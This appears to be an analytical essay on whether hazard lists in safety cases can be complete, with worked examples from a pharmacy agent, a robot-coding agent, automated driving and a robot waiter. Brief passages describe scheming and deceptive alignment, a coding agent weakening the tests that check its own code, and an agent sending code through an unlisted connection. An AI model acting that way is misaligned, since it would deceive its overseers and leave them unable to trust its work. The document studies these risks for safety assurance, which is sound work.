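Wisakanto and colleagues start from nuclear and aerospace practice and aim for breadth. They would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than a precise answer to the wrong one. Their taxonomy has five levels, with individual hazards at the bottom and, at the top, an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (the inputs, tools and surroundings that let it act) and the areas of life it can affect.

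Wisakanto and colleagues claim broad structural coverage for the top level of their hazard hierarchy and aim for comprehensive coverage down to the third. They make no such claim for the two lowest levels, where assessors have to add hazards specific to their system, and they state that nobody can list every way AI could cause harm. The upper levels of a nuclear master logic diagram also have a stronger claim to completeness than the lower ones, but physics supports that claim. Wisakanto and colleagues instead derive their categories from general principles about how an agent perceives and affects the world. This is a sensible way to organise a search, but it does not prove that every route to harm passes through a listed state.

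Assessors search the taxonomy one aspect at a time, imagining that aspect at the highest level plausible for the system while holding the others fixed. For the pharmacy, they might ask what the agent could do if it had the widest access to the server that its environment allows but was no more capable. They also look separately for harm from incompetence, such as misreading a dose, and harm from competence, such as refunding everyone to meet a target for closing complaints.

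Varying one aspect at a time can miss harm that requires moderate increases in two or three. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore add a step for interactions, but a list of 50 aspects has 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. Assessors have to sample these, so the result depends on their judgement at this level too.

### Making the model true by restricting the system

Engineers can limit what an agent is able to do until a simple description of it is true, instead of describing everything it might do. In the weakest useful model of the pharmacy agent, it may give any permitted command with any permitted values at any moment. Every language model fits this description, whatever its training, as long as separate software rejects all other outputs and the agent has no other way to act. Engineers can then prove refinement for that software, which is short and has a specification, without proving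 anything about the weights.

The analysts have to show that the rest of the pharmacy prevents the hazards even if the agent gives the worst possible commands. They can do some of this by enforcing limits outside the agent.

| Claim in the model | How the pharmacy can enforce it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can give only five commands | A separate program rejects any other output | The program has a fault |
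| The agent refunds each order at most once, and never more than the price paid | The payment system checks its own records | The recorded price is wrong |
| No controlled drug leaves without approval | The dispatch desk accepts only orders that the pharmacist has signed electronically | The pharmacist signs without reading |
| The agent can reach only the pharmacy's own systems | Its computer has no other network connection | One of those systems passes messages on |

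The last column lists ordinary engineering problems, which people can investigate without understanding the language model. The problem involving the pharmacist is the hardest to deal with, because an agent that sends 400 requests in a morning can make careful approval impossible without breaking any rule. The owners would also have to limit the number of requests.

Limits can also cap a loss. If the agent may refund up to £20 on each of 1,000 orders, it can give away at most £20,000. A daily limit of £500 reduces this to £500 a day, whatever the agent does. But if the pharmacy recalls a batch of medicine and owes 200 customers £20 each, the same limit lets the agent refund only 25 of them that day.

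Restricting replies to customers creates more work for the staff. The owners could allow only prewritten answers, which would give the pharmacist a finite list to check. But customers ask many things that no prewritten answer covers, such as whether they can take a tablet with grapefruit juice. If the pharmacy receives 1,000 messages a day and 300 of them need a person for four minutes each, the staff have 20 hours of extra work every day. Without the command line, they also have to repair the supplier's delivery files themselves.

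Mylius lists lost productivity as one of the six losses, and gives the example of an agent that is no longer helpful. A company that takes this loss seriously has to account for the productivity it loses by restricting its agent. It can start with a narrow set of commands and add others one at a time, analysing each before the agent receives it. This suits a pharmacy, which knows roughly what it wants its agent to do. It works less well for the developer of a general-purpose model, because many customers buy the model to connect it to tools the developer has never seen.

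## Relative completeness claims in safety cases for open-ended AI

The pharmacy's owners could make their system model true by restricting the agent, but restrictions cost more when a company wants an AI model for its open-ended abilities. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, invent such a company. RobotCorp makes robots that work alongside people, and it wants a general-purpose coding agent to write code for them. If its engineers based a safety case on a hazard list, they would have to argue roughly as follows:

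1. Within the frame, every loss passes through a listed hazard.
2. The frame fits the deployed system. It includes the losses people care about, and the system does nothing that the system model rules out.
3. Safeguards control each listed hazard to a stated degree.
4. The safeguards therefore prevent the losses to a stated degree.

The argument is valid, but doubt about the second premise can swamp everything else. Let h₁ to hₙ be the probabilities that each listed hazard occurs in the agent's first year, and let q be the probability that the real system leaves the frame in that year. If the first premise is true, then:

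> P(loss) ≤ h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ + q

Ten hazards, each with a probability of 1 in 100,000, add up to 1 in 10,000. If the engineers are only 99% sure that the frame holds, q is 1% and the limit rises to 1.01%, about 100 times as high. Halving the probability of all ten hazards would lower the limit only to 1.005%. The true risk may be much smaller, since leaving the frame need not hurt anyone, but the engineers cannot claim a lower figure from this argument.

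### Evidence for the premises

The first premise is easiest to support for injuries. Whatever code the agent has written, a robot arm must first be close to a worker and moving fast enough to hurt before it can injure them by striking them. The hazard "arm moving fast near a person" therefore covers causes nobody has thought of. No comparable argument covers the agent's other effects, such as leaking the company's designs, because a leak can consist of ordinary text sent through an ordinary channel, with no measurable event beforehand. RobotCorp and its customers may also disagree about which losses to include.

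Barrett and colleagues consider only harm that results from scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues aims of its own. They chose this source of harm partly because Google DeepMind had already published a possible safety case for it. That is a sensible way to try out a method, but a company that considered only scheming would leave out injuries from ordinary programming mistakes.

Engineers can support the second premise with enforced restrictions, tests and records from operation, but they cannot show that the model is true in every detail. Barrett and colleagues ask whether its simplifications are "true enough" for the decision at hand, an idea they take from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. For example, the assumption that reviewers notice dangerous code may be true enough for a one-week trial on a robot inside a cage, but not for automatic updates to every customer.

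This standard is more reasonable than perfect accuracy, but someone still has to know roughly what a simplification leaves out, and the developers in the two 2026 incidents did not. A coding agent can also interfere with the evidence. Barrett and colleagues found that attacks on the assurance infrastructure, meaning the tools and processes that support the safety case, can lead to harm. Unlike a worn brake, an agent with access to RobotCorp's test software could weaken the tests meant to check its own code.

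Most testing of AI models bears on the third premise. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced the risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. If 1% were the rate per task, an agent that did 10,000 tasks a month could still scheme in 100 of them. By the rule of three, testers would need about 300,000 tasks without a case of scheming to show with 95% confidence that the rate was below 1 in 100,000. The tasks would also have to resemble those the agent will do in use. This is the most serious difficulty for an open-ended system, because its users keep giving it new kinds of task.

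### The sceptic's dilemma

A sceptic can accept all this and still argue that the first premise is never worth having:

1. Analysts can write a hazard list at any level between losses and causes.
2. Close to the losses, they can easily show that the list is complete, but it tells designers little. "A worker is about to be injured" is an example.
3. Close to the causes, each entry tells designers what to fix, but nobody can show that the list is complete. "The code confuses millimetres with inches" is one of countless programming mistakes.
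4. So the first premise either says little or lacks support.

Unlike the triviality objection, this argument applies even to analysts who chose their frame in good faith. Its weak step is the last one, because the second and third statements describe only the two ends of the scale. There may be a level in between at which people can both check that the list is complete and use it in a design. Minimum separation between aircraft is one such level, and "arm moving fast near a person" may be another. The sceptic can answer that these are lucky cases in which physics makes such a level available. Automated driving and service robots are harder tests because nobody can fully describe their surroundings.

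### A budget for collisions

Under ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, engineers pair hazards with driving situations, much as in the truck study with its 88 pairs, and derive safety goals from the pairs. Warg, Johansson and colleagues (2020), in *The Quantitative Risk Norm*, argue that this does not work for a self-driving vehicle, because the number of situations is virtually infinite and the vehicle's own decisions affect which ones it meets. For example, weak brakes are dangerous if a human driver expects strong ones, but an automated system that takes this weakness into account can slow down and keep a greater distance.

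Warg and colleagues therefore start from the consequences. They set a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, such as light injuries or deaths. They then sort every possible incident into types and give each type a share of these maximums. For a pedestrian or cyclist, their examples are an approach at more than 10 km/h to within a metre, a collision below 10 km/h, and a collision between 10 and 70 km/h. The condition for each class of consequence j is:

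> f₁ⱼ + f₂ⱼ + … + fₙⱼ < Fⱼ

Here fₖⱼ is how often incident type k leads to consequence j, and Fⱼ is the maximum for that consequence. The figures in the following example are per 100 million hours of driving. They are invented, except for the split of slow collisions into 70% light and 30% moderate injuries, which is an illustration from Warg and colleagues.

| | Incidents | Light injuries | Moderate injuries | Deaths |
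|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision below 10 km/h | 20 | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| Collision at 10–70 km/h | 5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 25 | 15 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| Maximum | | 20 | 8 | 2 |

Moderate injuries exceed their maximum. The engineers could fix this by lowering the allowance for slow collisions from 20 to 18, which would bring moderate injuries down to 7.9. The safety goal would then be to keep slow collisions below 18 per 100 million hours.

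Warg and colleagues say that such a classification can be "complete by definition". This is right for direct collisions, because every collision happens at some speed and engineers can divide the range of speeds without gaps. The printed examples stop at 70 km/h, so a full list would need another type for faster collisions. Completeness is harder to achieve for other incidents. A passenger thrown forward by sudden braking has not collided with anything outside the vehicle and would need a separate type. Warg and colleagues also acknowledge that incidents the vehicle provokes between other road users may be difficult to define. For incidents with more than two parties, they only surmise that engineers can add up the pairs.

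The list is more useful than a catch-all because engineers can measure speed and distance and give each type a number. But a designer given the goal of fewer than 18 slow collisions still has to work out how to achieve it. Warg and colleagues expect engineers to keep analysing situations when they design the vehicle. The sceptic can fairly reply that the argument still depends on an endless list, now in the third premise instead of the first.

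Listing collisions by type is still worthwhile because the list can cover situations that nobody thought of. If the analysis of situations omits a horse-drawn carriage on a motorway, a collision with one still belongs to a listed type as long as "other road user" is a category, and engineers can count it against the risk budget. Setting the budget also requires people to state which losses they would accept. Warg and colleagues note that a vehicle could meet its limit on deaths even if all the victims were children, which hardly anyone would find acceptable.

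Engineers again rely on assumptions about the surroundings when they turn the budget into a design. *A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) gives the highest acceptable probability of hitting a pedestrian in one encounter as the average time between encounters divided by the shortest acceptable average time between collisions. If a pedestrian steps out once every 10 hours and the norm allows one collision in 10 million hours, that probability is 10 / 10,000,000, or one in a million. If pedestrians actually step out every hour, a vehicle built to this figure will hit one every million hours, ten times as often as the norm allows. The second premise would then be false, even though the goals would still be complete.

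### The robot waiter's surroundings

The other test concerns robots that move among people. Harper and Caleb-Solly (2021), in *Towards an Ontological Framework for Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, use the example of a robot waiter. Its designers will plan for customers, tables and drinks, but they may overlook holes in the floor, children who are not ordering, and guide dogs, because dealing with these is not part of the robot's task. Environmental survey hazard analysis is a method for finding interactions outside the robot's task. Analysts go through guide words for features of the surroundings, ask how the robot might interact with each kind, and record any possible harm.

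Harper and Caleb-Solly want analysts to be able to show that they have considered every category of feature, even if they cannot list every instance. One reason is that British law requires developers to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable. A developer that overlooks a hazard a competent safety engineer could plausibly have identified cannot claim to have found all the foreseeable ones. The developer does not choose this standard of completeness, but it is vague for technology that few engineers have experience with.

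The original guide words sort features by how they might appear to the robot's sensors, for example as points or lines. Harper and Caleb-Solly admit that this scheme "lacks any objective proof of completeness". They turned to ontology, the formal study of what kinds of things exist, to find such a proof. One scheme they adapt, by the philosopher Eddy Zemach, divides individual things into four types by their bounds in space and time. It may well be exhaustive, but a designer who knows that a guide dog is bounded in space still does not know that the robot must avoid running over the dog's tail.

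Harper and Caleb-Solly expect gaps to appear once analysts move from these abstract types to a particular domain. Engineers might list every kind of junction, bend and straight section, for example, but they can combine these into endless new roads. Harper and Caleb-Solly hope that the formal scheme will at least turn "unknown unknowns" into known ones. It would do so only in part, because a team could learn that its category of animals is open-ended and still not know which animal it had missed.

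The method has been tried only on small or partial problems and in workshops where most participants were not safety practitioners. Even so, it can help designers choose test scenarios and training examples. For the robot waiter, an incident classification like Warg and colleagues' would be a better basis for the first premise. It would include types such as "robot touches a living thing with more than a stated force", which covers the guide dog even if nobody has thought of dogs. Designers can then use the survey to look for causes.

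The dilemma therefore fails where every route to a loss includes a step people can measure. Engineers can sometimes create such a step for software agents, as the pharmacy could with its refund limits. They have no equivalent for harm an agent causes by persuading or misinforming someone, because the harmful sentence may look like a harmless one.

### The missing premise in AI safety-case proposals

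Most proposals for AI safety cases focus on the third premise. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) lists sixteen building-block arguments and rates each on how soon developers could make it, how much confidence it could give, and whether it would work for very powerful systems. None gets the top rating on all three. The best-rated arguments include monitoring and testbeds, which help show that known dangers are under control. According to Feakins and colleagues, the proposal covers only catastrophes involving thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage.

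Another early proposal, by Marie Buhl and colleagues in 2024, considered a wider range of hazards, such as AI helping people make weapons. It started from the view that there was "little clarity on what frontier AI safety cases would look like" (quoted by Feakins and colleagues).

Later work covers more of the model's surroundings. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) propose a "Balanced, Integrated and Grounded" argument that takes a whole-system approach. This should help with the second premise, since a model can contribute to a loss through the people and software around it. But analysts still have to decide where the system ends, and each component they add brings further interactions to consider.

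Mylius addresses missed hazards most directly. In their published frameworks, developers mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but no systematic way to identify hazards. Mylius argues that without one, nobody can be highly certain that a safety case covers every significant risk. Mylius proposes a safety case pattern based on STPA, in which the developer first claims that it has prevented each loss, then supports this with claims about hazards, unsafe control actions, loss scenarios and, finally, safeguards. The aim is to "build confidence that the safety case has not missed any causal factors".

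The pattern makes the first premise easier to find, because that premise is the step from "we have prevented these hazards" to "we have prevented this loss". A reviewer can point to that step and ask for evidence, but the pattern does not supply it, and a developer could fill in every box using an incomplete list of hazards.

Writing from a safety engineering perspective, Feakins and colleagues say it is "unclear currently which hazardous events should be identified in a frontier AI system". They ask, for instance, whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars in damage, and who should decide. They also criticize developers for looking for problems in a finished model. They compare this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because test aircraft do not crash.

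This criticism is sound, but the example Feakins and colleagues give has the same gap. Its top claim is that an AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, and they support this by arguing that the developer has controlled two hazardous events. One is a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other is deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developer's aims but does not. They describe these as "two of many potentially hazardous events", so they do not claim the list is complete. A developer who copied the example would need to either add a third branch arguing that no other event matters or narrow the top claim.

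### Claims with conditions

A narrower claim can include the conditions it depends on. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) puts such claims in their own category, separate from simple assertions of safety. RobotCorp might claim that the agent's code will not cause a serious injury before the end of March if certain assumptions hold. Its engineers would write each assumption into the safety case as a claim, decide how to monitor it, and name an event that would void the case.

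| Assumption | What RobotCorp monitors | Event that voids the case |
|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot send code directly to a robot | Network connections from the agent's computer | Any connection to a robot |
| An engineer reviews every change | Signed reviews and the time each one took | An unreviewed change reaches a customer |
| The supplier does not alter the model | The model's version number | A new version |
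| Only trained adults work near the robots | Reports from customers' sites | A robot operates where children can reach it |

Naming the events in advance makes it harder for managers to explain away a breach. When a breach occurs, RobotCorp should stop relying on the safety case, stop shipping the agent's code and reanalyse the system. If the engineers used Mylius's pattern, they can trace which claims depend on the false assumption and may not have to start again.

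Some broken assumptions allow a gentler response. *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs* (Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues) proposes that an automated vehicle should assess during the journey whether it is meeting its risk norm. The assessment would consider the vehicle's capability, external conditions, and how well the vehicle and other road users could control an adverse event. If pedestrians stepped out more often than the designers had assumed, the vehicle could slow down before the error used up its risk budget.

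Monitoring, like Leveson's proposal to record assumptions, covers only the assumptions that someone has recognised. RobotCorp depends on its supplier when monitoring some of them. Barrett and colleagues say that customers would benefit from safety cases for the AI models they build on, but developers do not currently provide them. The triggers can also be too sensitive. If the supplier releases a new version every month, the case becomes void twelve times a year, and tired reviewers may start to renew it without much thought.

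### After a breach

Suppose RobotCorp discovers an unlisted connection through which the agent has been sending code to customers' robots for 30 days. The engineers can close the connection, add it to the system model and look for new hazards. These steps protect people from then on, and other companies can check for the same fault. Barrett and colleagues raise three difficulties with a claim that the company can take the agent down in time. Time passes between detection and response, the agent's capabilities may grow while the claim is in force, and some of its code may already be in products.

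The last of these takes a long time even if nobody has been hurt. If the agent made 50 changes a day, engineers have 1,500 changes to review. At 20 minutes each, the review takes 500 hours, and in the meantime customers must either stop using their robots or accept the risk. Some losses are also permanent. RobotCorp can withdraw bad code, but it cannot take back a design that has leaked to a competitor, and no later analysis will undo an injury.

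Closing the connection doesn't restore the engineers' confidence in their frame either. Suppose they had been 90% sure that their method of building frames misses something important only one time in 100, and had given a 10% chance that it does so one time in five. Before the breach, they would have put the chance of a serious gap at 2.9%. After finding one, they should be only 31% sure that their method has the lower failure rate, and the next frame it produces has about a 14% chance of a serious gap. To lower that chance, they need to change how they search, for instance by asking a second team to model the system without seeing the first team's diagram.
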